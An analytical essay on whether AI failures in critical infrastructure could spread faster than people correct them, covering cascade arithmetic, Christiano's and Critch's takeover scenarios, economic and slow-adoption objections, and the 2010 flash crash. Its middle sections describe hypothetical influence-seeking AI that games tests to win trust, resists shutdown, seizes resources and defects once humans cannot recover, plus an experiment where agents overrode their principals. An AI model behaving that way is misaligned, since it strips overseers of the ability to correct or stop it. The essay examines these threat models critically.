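# AI failures in critical services that spread faster than people can correct them

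## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Critical services, such as electricity, payments, air traffic control, cloud computing and defence, are those whose loss quickly harms many people. Their operators have relied on automation for decades and are now adding AI. Some of the new systems only give advice, while others, called AI agents, take actions such as changing software or placing orders. Engineers have long secured critical services by keeping networks separate and keeping decisions at a human pace. *SoK* (2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, argues that AI makes both practices harder to maintain.

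The worry is that when an AI system in a critical service gets something wrong, other systems that use its output or react to its actions go wrong too, all within seconds or minutes. The people in charge need longer than that to work out what is happening. By the time they step in, the fault has spread so widely that switching off the original system no longer helps, and a whole sector may be down. A milder case occurred on 6 May 2010, when ordinary trading programs helped drive American share prices down and up again within the hour. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an extreme scenario in which failures of automation spread through the entire economy and people never regain control.

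Put like that, the argument is easy to nod along to, partly because it runs several claims together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that in any story of AI catastrophe the first failure, its spread, the failure of the safeguards and the loss of any way back each need their own explanation. Evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. Taking the argument apart in this spirit gives five conditions, all of which have to hold together:

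1. AI systems act in critical services without a person approving each action.
2. The systems depend on one another, so that one failure leads to others.
3. The failures spread within the correction time, which is the time people need to notice a failure, find its cause, decide what to do and act.
4. No automatic stop contains them. An automatic stop is a mechanism that halts or isolates a failing system without waiting for a person.
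5. The harm is severe, and recovery is slow or impossible.

Only the condition about approval mentions AI. The others could describe an ordinary blackout, and most of the cascades on record involved ordinary automation. Such cases are good evidence about how failures spread and how long people take to stop them, but they aren't evidence that AI makes either worse. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because infrastructure failures, market shocks and military errors all happen without advanced AI, somebody has to show how AI changes their likelihood, scale, speed, dependencies or controllability.

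There was little direct evidence of that kind at the start of 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents leave people fewer chances to intervene, errors can pass from one agent to the next, and agents built on the same model may fail together, but evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) opens with a hypothetical case in which an AI-run electricity grid blacks out a country.

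The threshold for severe harm also matters. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but still allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. In almost any country, a national blackout of a day or two would fall well short of the catastrophic threshold. Someone who accepts all five conditions for one country's payment system, for example, has accepted something serious, but concluding that the loss would be permanent takes a further argument about why people could not rebuild.

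### Cascading failure and common-cause failure

In a cascading failure, each part that fails causes further parts to fail. For example, when a power line trips, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which can then overheat and trip too. In a common-cause failure, which is often mistaken for a cascade, several parts fail together because they share a component, an input or a fault, and none of them brings down the next. A storm that knocks over pylons on five separate lines is a common cause. So is an error in an AI model that fifty banks use, if it leads each bank to make the same bad decision independently of the others.

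Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, gives an invented example of how a common-cause failure can turn into a spreading one. An AI agent rewrites a small piece of billing software and wrongly drops the last day of each billing period. Other agents' tests now fail because their code relies on that piece. So far the failures have a common cause, and repairing that piece fixes them all. But a second agent may make its failing test pass by dropping the last day in its own code too. Repairing the original piece would then leave the second agent's error in place, and a third agent could copy it from there.

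Real records rarely allow a clean separation between failures caused by earlier failures and failures that share an outside cause. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 10,942 automatic power-line outages that a North American utility logged over 14 years, counting any outage within an hour of the previous one as part of the same cascade. Each outage had an average of 0.55 successors in cascades that involved bad weather, and 0.13 in the others. Some of this difference probably arises because bad weather makes failures more likely to spread. But a storm also keeps hitting lines for hours, so some of the successors would have happened anyway, and it is impossible to tell which from the timestamps alone.

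Which remedies work depends on whether a failure spreads from part to part or comes from a fault the parts share. Barriers between parts slow a cascade but do nothing about a fault that is already in every part. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, reach the same conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, using a mathematical model of many AI agents built on one underlying AI model. Dividing the agents into separate groups limits contagion, but adding more agents never dilutes the risk they share. To reduce that shared risk, firms have to depend less on the one AI model or prevent the fault.

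### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, that systems with two properties are prone to accidents of this sort. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, so operators cannot foresee everything an action will do. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as quoted from the book in *When accidents are normal*. Where a system has both, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody planned for, and the operators will have neither the understanding nor the time to stop what follows. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

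Both properties correspond fairly directly to the five conditions. Tight coupling shortens the time between one failure and the next. Complexity lengthens the correction time, because people have to find the cause before they can fix it, and an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow would presumably lengthen it further. On Perrow's account, adding safety equipment does not reliably solve the problem, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. But his pessimism applies to a system's design, which can change. He noted that better organisation and better equipment had made air traffic control both simpler and more loosely coupled.

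The main reply came from researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts published *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a study of flight operations on American aircraft carriers. It challenged the view that organisations doing complex, hazardous work under tight coupling and severe time pressure will mostly fail spectacularly at some point. Flight operations at sea came closer to the limit of what people can manage than anything else the group had studied, yet crews kept performing. Although a carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, the researchers found it surprisingly flexible in daily work, held together by informal rules and relationships that the crew took for granted and seldom put into words.

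This is good evidence that tightly coupled organisations can operate safely, but it is less clear that the same holds for AI-run services. As *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges, the original studies looked at subunits such as the flight deck, which is only one part of a carrier and a smaller part of a navy. A sector of hundreds of firms has no single crew. More importantly, the flight deck stayed safe because people adapted on the spot. An operator who removes people from the approval step to gain speed loses some of that protection, unless something automatic replaces it.

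### The arithmetic of spread

How much do speed and linkage each matter? A very simple model helps. Let R be the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One failure causes R failures in the next round, those cause R² in the round after, and so on. If R is below one, the rounds shrink and the total settles at

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

That makes 2 failures at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9, counting the original one. The formula doesn't include time, so at R = 0.9 a cascade stops at about ten failures on average whether the rounds are a millisecond or a week apart.

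When R is above one, each round has more failures than the last, so the size of the latest round depends on how many rounds occur before a person or an automatic system stops the spread. If people need time T to make a correction and rounds are a time g apart, T/g rounds occur before the correction, and the last has about R^(T/g) failures. With R = 1.5 and rounds ten seconds apart, thirty rounds occur in five minutes, and the last has about 190,000 failures (1.5^30). An automatic stop at thirty seconds allows only three rounds, the last with about 3 failures. The table shows other cases, all with ten-second rounds.

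| Branching ratio | Spread halts after | Rounds | Failures in latest round | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 minutes | 30 | about 190,000 | about 575,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 minutes | 15 | about 440 | about 1,300 |
| 1.5 | 30 seconds | 3 | about 3 | about 8 |
| 1.1 | 5 minutes | 30 | about 17 | about 180 |
| 0.9 | 5 minutes | 30 | fewer than 0.1 | about 10 |

Failures outrun correction when both the ratio is well above one and many rounds fit into the correction time. Speed alone is not enough. At R = 1.1, if thirty rounds pass while people are still working out what is wrong, the latest round has only about 17 failures. Prevention can therefore target either the ratio or the number of rounds. Halving the correction time reduces the size of the latest round to its square root, which is a large reduction, but training will not get a control room from five minutes to thirty seconds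 for a fault it has never seen. An automatic stop might. This is why the argument depends so heavily on the condition about automatic stops, and why Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among their tests for AI in critical services.

A stop cannot call back a missile. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that no amount of monitoring or intervention while a system runs changes the probability of disaster from an irreversible event. Their proof assumes that intervention cannot affect when such an event strikes, which is close to assuming the conclusion, but it does identify the cases where responding within thirty seconds is no better than responding within five minutes. Stops can also disconnect healthy equipment. In the utility records, 12% of first outages involved more than one line at once. Dobson and colleagues suspect that one reason is substation circuit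 breakers that cut off two lines for a single fault.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula lets the number of failures grow without limit, but a real system has a finite number of parts that can fail. The utility's network had 614 lines. At R = 1.5 the running total passes 614 in the fourteenth round, after two minutes and twenty seconds, and from then on it exceeds the number of lines in the network. The ratio would have dropped well before that point, because a failing line has fewer working neighbours left to bring down.

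R is an average, so whether a failure spreads also depends on chance. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about four in ten single failures die out by themselves even at R = 1.5. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) consider this distribution reasonable for power outages in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*. The number of initial failures matters as well. A common-cause failure is different from a cascade, but it can put the same fault in a thousand places, and a cascade then multiplies that number. Even at R = 0.5, the total comes to about 2,000 failures.

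Faults can spread more easily than the average number of links suggests when some places have far more links than others. Russo examined 33,105 software changes written by AI agents and counted how many other open changes touched the same files as each one. The average was 2.6. But a fault is more likely to reach a change that has many links, so after following one link it would have about 108 onward links. Russo measured only the possible routes, and nobody knows how often faults take them. Links between kinds of failure matter too. In Qi and colleagues' simulations of blackouts on a standard test grid, the system was closer to the threshold when they counted line outages, lost load and cut-off substations together than when they counted each kind alone. For the same reason, an analyst who measures one service at a time may well underestimate the risk.

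R is also hard to estimate. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated a branching ratio for American markets from 1998 to 2010 and found that it had risen for reasons other than the growth in trading. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) reexamined that rise. Many earlier studies had found market statistics remarkably stable.

The argument's most awkward omission is that R can change during a cascade. Averaged over all 14 years, the utility's ratio was 0.28, and 84% of its cascades stopped after the first round. In the same records, however, Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that cascades became more likely to continue the longer they lasted. The curve he fitted implies a chance of about 17% that the first round leads to a second, 38% that the second leads to a third, and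 slightly over 50% that the third leads to a fourth. The pattern also appears in calm weather, so storms don't fully explain it. Dobson's curve implies that about one cascade in 200 would reach a tenth round, compared with fewer than one in 50,000 if the ratio stayed at 0.28.

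## Christiano's and Critch's scenarios of economy-wide automation failure

The power-line cascades that Dobson studied became more likely to continue the longer they lasted. In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano described something similar happening to a whole economy. In his scenario, each failure pushes other automated systems further from the conditions they can handle, so the branching ratio rises as failures spread. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a different route, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and people gradually lose the ability to stop them. Neither man gave his scenario a probability, and Christiano's median expectation was that people would avoid the catastrophe.

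### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano's scenario assumes that people have not solved intent alignment, his term for building AI systems that try to do what their makers want. Developers train a system by searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping whatever scores well. One of these may be to gain money, access or authority wherever possible. Christiano calls this influence-seeking, and it doesn't require malice or feelings. A system that behaves this way and understands its situation well enough will score highly in training, because high scores lead people to trust it with real work. Testing for good behaviour may not weed it out, since passing the test also helps it gain influence.

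Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, and the system might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

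People then come to rely on these systems because they provide useful services, give sensible policy advice and make money for their owners. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. People deal with each case as it arises, but the overall danger is hard to measure and expensive to reduce, so they may put off drastic action until they get a clear warning. Christiano points out that if they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Eventually the economy depends on automation so heavily that people could not recover from what he calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together.

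Christiano expects the catastrophe to begin during an ordinary emergency, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery first becomes impossible and because the emergency itself causes some automated systems to go wrong. Machine learning systems are known to be most reliable in situations that resemble their training data, and they may behave badly in others. When a few systems go wrong, they change the conditions in which other systems operate, so those systems also face situations unlike their training data.

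Christiano gives no example, but a hypothetical one could begin with a cyberattack that closes a large port for a week. The software that restocks supermarkets was trained on data from ordinary years, and as the shelves empty it orders five times the usual amount. Freight-booking software responds to the surge by moving lorries away from hospital suppliers. Companies rush to find new suppliers and pay them unusual amounts. A bank's fraud-detection software has learned to treat that pattern as theft, so it blocks thousands of payments. This is a cascade, because each program's output makes the next program's situation less like its training. It also has a common cause, because all the programs share the same weakness of continuing to do what worked in training after conditions have changed. In Christiano's scenario, people make the failure worse as fear spreads and the usual incentives stop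 working.

Systems that seek influence have another reason to fail together. As long as people can recover from a failure, they can switch off a system that misbehaves, so it best keeps its influence by behaving well. Once people cannot recover, all such systems lose this reason to behave well at about the same time.

Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure without a large effort beforehand to reduce their dependence on machines, which might itself be very expensive. Automated defences don't obviously solve the problem. A monitor that catches influence-seeking has to understand more than the systems it watches, so it probably has to be an AI system too, subject to the same pressures in its own training. The influence-seeking systems are still there after the emergency, and people probably can't get rid of them.

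### Brittle systems and influence-seeking ones

By Christiano's account, those leftover systems are the main difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident. Without them, the dependence, the local shock and the spread from system to system could still happen, since these require only brittle software in wide use. But people can turn brittle software off, go back to an older version or do the job by hand, and the software will not resist. The damage could still be terrible if a country went without food deliveries or power for weeks, but permanent loss would need some further cause, such as people having forgotten how to do the work.

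The two versions therefore require different evidence. We can learn a good deal about brittle, interdependent systems from records of past outages, but not whether an AI system would hold on to power when it had the chance.

One reader who went back to Christiano's essay found that it never specifies what the failing systems are doing and doesn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. The reader wondered whether AI would have to control the army or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. The reader found no answers and came away thinking the scenario was less likely.

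The researcher Carl Shulman thought that Christiano's essay misled people into imagining a takeover without force, when by that stage any effective army would be automated. Christiano agreed that he had understated how bad the end state would be. But he expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because humanity could fail in easier ways than by losing a war, and he stood by his example of military leaders who give an order and find it ignored. If Shulman is right, recovery depends on who commands the force needed to shut systems down, as well as on whether engineers can restart a grid. Shulman also doubted that a partial failure would last. He thought that people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the rest, and that people who could no longer do so would go on to lose nearly everything. But he could imagine some countries losing control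 of their AI systems while others kept it.

Richard Ngo, another researcher, asked why influence-seeking systems would let a catastrophe happen. He argued that the most influential ones have the most to lose, so they should police one another. He noted that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this didn't make it likely, because the leaders would first have to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination may be unnecessary. A system might act because it predicts that people will eventually take its influence away, or because it expects to gain more during the disaster. In China's warlord era, many military commanders became independent rulers during the same period without any binding pact. Ngo answered that a group of systems as powerful as today's companies would struggle to cause a catastrophe against opposition, but a group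 as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily.

Dai also complained more generally that AI could go wrong in many ways and that one vivid story tends to draw attention away from the others.

### Critch's production web

In Critch's scenario, software companies sell an assistant that analyzes a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes between staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities are soon trading with one another faster than human-run firms can manage, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything the others need. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. Within a few years most of these firms have no human workers, though the departing staff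 get generous severance pay.

Nobody can say exactly what these firms are aiming at, because their objectives are encoded in large networks of numbers that were tuned early on for productive business practices. Regulators struggle to follow the firms' activities, since the firms have replaced bank money with digital currencies and left no paper trail. Courts are little help because American competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, who are getting wonderful goods at very low prices. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep producing and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot survive.

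Critch tells this story several times with different details, to make the point that the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the trade. Governments in that version demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract them and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or lose importance. Critch compares competition to produce to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He argues that fixing or shutting down one company likewise achieves little, because another will take its place. He would both build AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction and reduce the competitive pressure.

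No step in the slow versions requires a system that pursues influence for its own sake, but competition alone isn't enough to produce the outcome Critch describes. One reply to his essay asked at what point a firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would start acting against them, given that it could be as automated and efficient as its rivals. Competition explains why firms automate, but to explain why they would use up the water their owners drink, Critch relies on objectives that have drifted away from what anyone wanted.

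The production web also differs from a cascading failure because nothing in it breaks down. It adds to the argument by explaining why people might leave a dangerous system running. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem, but without extinction as the outcome. In their version, an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. That seems quite believable for a bank or a hospital.

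Critch also describes a faster version, in which automated organisations that make deals in a new digital currency are doing business with almost every major company by day 150. He takes no position on how fast this could really happen. Even at that pace, people would have months to react, far longer than they would have with a fault that spreads in minutes.

The table shows how far each author argues for the five conditions.

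| Condition | Christiano | Critch |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts without approval of each action | Argues for it: the systems are useful, and states that hold back fall behind | Argues for it from competition between firms and between countries |
| One failure leads to others | Argues for it from the limits of training, without naming particular links | Argues that firms come to depend on one another, but no fault spreads |
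| Spread outruns the correction time | Assumes it | Assumes that people recognise the danger too late, over months or years |
| No automatic stop contains it | Argues that AI monitors may be unreliable, and leaves out simpler stops | Leaves out automatic stops, and argues that people could not bear a shutdown |
| Harm is severe and recovery slow or impossible | Argues for it from the influence-seeking systems that remain | Argues for it from dependence, and assumes that the firms exhaust vital resources |

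Neither Christiano nor Critch gives much support to the condition that most distinguishes a runaway failure from a bad policy, which is that the failure spreads faster than people can correct it. Critch does usefully remark that he thinks tight coupling tends to lead to more tight coupling, because engineers often patch the problems of one tight link by adding another.

### Hanson's objection from economics

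The economist Robin Hanson answered Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He treats an AI system as what economists call an agent, someone paid to help another person, the principal. Because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can collect extra income, called agency rent, and the principal gets less of what they wanted. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Christiano's scenario requires them to grow so much faster that people end up catastrophically worse off than they were without the agents. Hanson knows of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports this. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet the losses in these models are usually modest. Hanson also finds it far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch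 would do better with less capable advisers.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous, but it is a weaker objection to the rest of Christiano's scenario. Hanson's list of things that do make agency problems worse includes actions that the principal can't observe and agents that can easily coordinate. Thousands of copies of one AI model, working faster than anyone can watch, could well meet both conditions.

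A young monarch needs courts and loyal officers who can catch a thieving adviser, and people who delegate to powerful AI agents would likewise need institutions that can detect and punish abuses. Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), concludes that we can't count on institutions to do this. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), a follow-up written with Tom Davidson, says the economists' models are useful only if they capture the relevant parts of the AI scenarios. A model in which the principal can always enforce the contract would not capture the part that worries Christiano.

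There is a little experimental evidence that AI agents can act against their principals' objectives. According to a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both overrode their principal's objectives. Hanson and Christiano disagree about whether this conflict gets worse as systems become more capable, and a test of two old models on one shopping task can't settle that.

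Hanson's objection applies only to the influence-seeking half of the story. A loyal adviser can still give terrible advice in an unfamiliar situation, and many loyal advisers with the same education may all give the same terrible advice. Hanson also thought it was much too early to work on such problems, and compared doing so to worrying about cars in the year 1000. That view was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now that operators are giving AI agents real work in critical services.

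### Slow adoption and resilience

Both scenarios depend on AI being used in nearly every part of the economy. Christiano acknowledges this, and adds that if AI progress were very fast, broad deployment would be less likely and the same failure would happen inside an AI laboratory instead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly however quickly the technology improves. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

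Where mistakes are costly, they expect adoption to be slower still. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, and give the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

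Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of machines that act faster than they do. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automated tools handle the parts that need superhuman speed, while people stay in charge of the whole. Engineers can give AI systems automatic stops, safe states to fall back to, and only the access the job requires. They can also make the systems' actions reversible.

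The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controls of this kind are enough if the AI system itself has the wrong aims.

The evidence for slow adoption is real but rather narrow, because it comes mostly from decisions about individual people, where someone harmed by a wrong answer may complain or sue. Software companies generally don't need a regulator's permission to change how their own systems run. Hospitals, banks and grid operators buy software and computing from these companies, so a cautious hospital may still depend on a much less cautious supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also acknowledge that a single company's AI agent could do catastrophic damage if it controlled almost every consumer device, though they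 consider that concentration of power the bigger problem.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

In another essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main precedent is computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and have caused billions of dollars in damage. People kept the internet open and responded with better operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws. They admit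 the process was not painless, since for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. Many agencies and companies have to act together, and the American government in particular is bad at coordinating them.

The essay makes a decent case that people could build resilience, though it concedes that governments have done too little to build it. It is mostly about deliberate misuse, and the history of computer worms fits Christiano's scenario only in part. Worms came in many sizes, and people survived each one and learned from it, whereas Christiano is worried about a first large failure after a run of small ones that everyone handled well.

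### Competition and human checks

The main reply to the case for slow adoption is that cautious adopters lose to less cautious competitors. If one bank's staff approve every transaction and a rival's software approves them instantly, customers will tend to move to the rival. Christiano applies this to countries, and expects those that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Critch's whole story depends on the same competitive pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a good part of the point. They write that having a person approve every action gives up much of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the approach "is outcompeted by a less safe solution".

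They disagree about what follows. Races to cut safety costs were common in American steamboating, mining and meatpacking, but they argue that such a race ends once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was later set to close. As a counterexample, they cite social media companies, which competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms. Regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

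A failure that spreads through many firms' AI systems is more like the harm done by social media than like a car crash, because most of the harm falls on people outside the firms responsible. By the time the failure has passed through a dozen companies, it may also be very hard to tell whose fault it was. Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning therefore implies that the market won't provide enough safety here and that regulators will have to ensure it.

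Competition weakens some safeguards more than others, though. Human approval slows every action, so a firm gains by dropping it. An automatic stop has little effect until it trips, so a firm that has one can run as fast as its rivals on a normal day. Firms have more reason to cut fallbacks, which keep a service running when its automated system is off, because spare equipment and trained staff cost money every year and earn nothing in a year without failures. The argument from competition therefore gives strong reason to expect firms to drop human approval, fairly strong reason to expect slow recovery, and little reason to think that automatic stops will disappear.

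### Starting action, path and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that one consequential action by an AI system could set off failures that spread through existing dependencies, even if the system does nothing more. But their demand that each step have its own explanation still applies to the starting action, the path and the barriers.

Christiano's story does poorly on this test. He names the kinds of emergency that might come first, but says only that a few AI systems then "go off the rails". His path is better, because systems can misbehave outside the conditions of their training. Still, he never identifies a system whose output another system relies on, so we cannot estimate a branching ratio or compare the speed of the spread with the correction time. He discusses automated monitoring as a barrier and explains why it might not work, but does not mention order limits, manual controls,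 stockpiles or help from countries that the failure has not reached.

The port example can pass the test, partly because it is invented. The starting action is the restocking software's fivefold order. The trouble then spreads from orders to freight and worsens the disruption behind the blocked payments. To stop it, a supermarket could cap the size of automatic orders, a dispatcher could reserve lorries for hospitals, and the bank could return to a simpler rule once its software had blocked a set number of payments. These ordinary safeguards could all fail at once if the supermarket, the dispatcher and the bank relied on the same cloud provider and the cyberattack had also hit that provider. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protections which look separate often share such a dependency.

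But even then, the port reopens after a dreadful month. To show how such a disruption could lead to Christiano's ending, someone would have to explain which systems prevent people from making repairs, what those systems control, and how they keep that control while people try to switch them off.

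## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike Christiano's scenario, the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 left time-stamped trading records that let investigators reconstruct most of the sequence. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The selling program at the centre of the crash was ordinary automation that followed a fixed rule. Some of the other programs may have used machine learning, which outsiders can't check because trading firms keep their code secret, but the staffs' explanation doesn't depend on it.

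### From the first sale to the pause

Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5%. The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Standing offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. The program was designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale on this scale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours, compared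 with about twenty minutes this time.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding many contracts at once. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

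With few other buyers left, the high-frequency firms began selling to one another. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7% in fifteen seconds. Most of that drop took about half a second, in which CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, recorded a fall of 12.75 points on the sale of just 1,100 contracts.

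At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic stop at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

### Why five seconds were enough

The fund's rule created a feedback loop, and a rough calculation shows how it could have grown. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands k times within the minute. That would add k contracts to the volume, so the program would sell 0.09k more contracts in the next minute. At k = 5, each contract sold leads to only 0.45 further sales and the extra selling dies away, but once k passes about 11, each minute's sale is larger than the last. The published figures don't include k for the fund's own contracts, and other people's trades also raised the volume. Still, the high-frequency firms made about 135 trades for every contract they added in those fourteen seconds, so k could plausibly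 have gone well above 11 for a short time.

The pause did not stop the fund's program, which kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising. But nobody could resell a contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to arrive. The regulators' staffs thought that prices had been moving too fast for ordinary investors to be able, or perhaps willing, to buy enough. CME Group's August 2026 documentation gives much the same rationale for *Velocity Logic*, its version of this mechanism. When a price moves too far within a set time, matching stops, and customers can enter, change or cancel orders to re-establish proper prices.

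Prices might have turned without the pause, since the E-Mini was by then more than 5% cheaper than at 2:41. The timing makes that less likely, but one crash isn't enough to rule it out. The exchange's stop depended only on price and time, so nobody had to understand the crash to stop it. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

### The spread to single shares

Traders who bought the cheap futures sold shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market. The sudden drop triggered automatic stops that many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had built into their own systems. Staff at these firms then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether their systems could cope with the volume and how much they could afford to lose. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others switched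 to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded.

Each firm had a sensible reason to pause, but together the pauses left the market short of buyers. Orders to sell at any price kept coming, including many that ordinary investors had set up in advance to limit their losses. Some of these orders reached stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that firms post when they have to offer a price but don't want to trade. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

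The New York Stock Exchange also had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share after a sharp move. It took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, for Accenture at 2:46:10 and for 3M at 2:50:36. According to CME Group, all three kept falling as orders went to other trading venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. CME Group had an interest in blaming the stock market, but the regulators' staffs also found that some shares kept falling after futures had begun to recover.

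Automatic trading stops helped end the crash in futures but made it worse in shares. The futures exchange could pause trading for every buyer and seller of the E-Mini at once. In shares, trading firms' own stops removed buyers while sellers kept selling, and the New York Stock Exchange's stop did not halt trading on other venues.

By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. Over 98% of the shares traded in the preceding twenty minutes had sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled the worst of the remaining trades, more than 20,000 of them in over 300 securities. The main indices closed about 3% down.

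### The dispute over the cause

CME Group denied that trading in its futures had caused the crash. In a reply quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. This comparison is weaker than it seems because it relies on volume, the same misleading measure that the fund's program used. If two firms pass a contract back and forth ten times, it adds ten to the volume even though neither firm has agreed to keep it.

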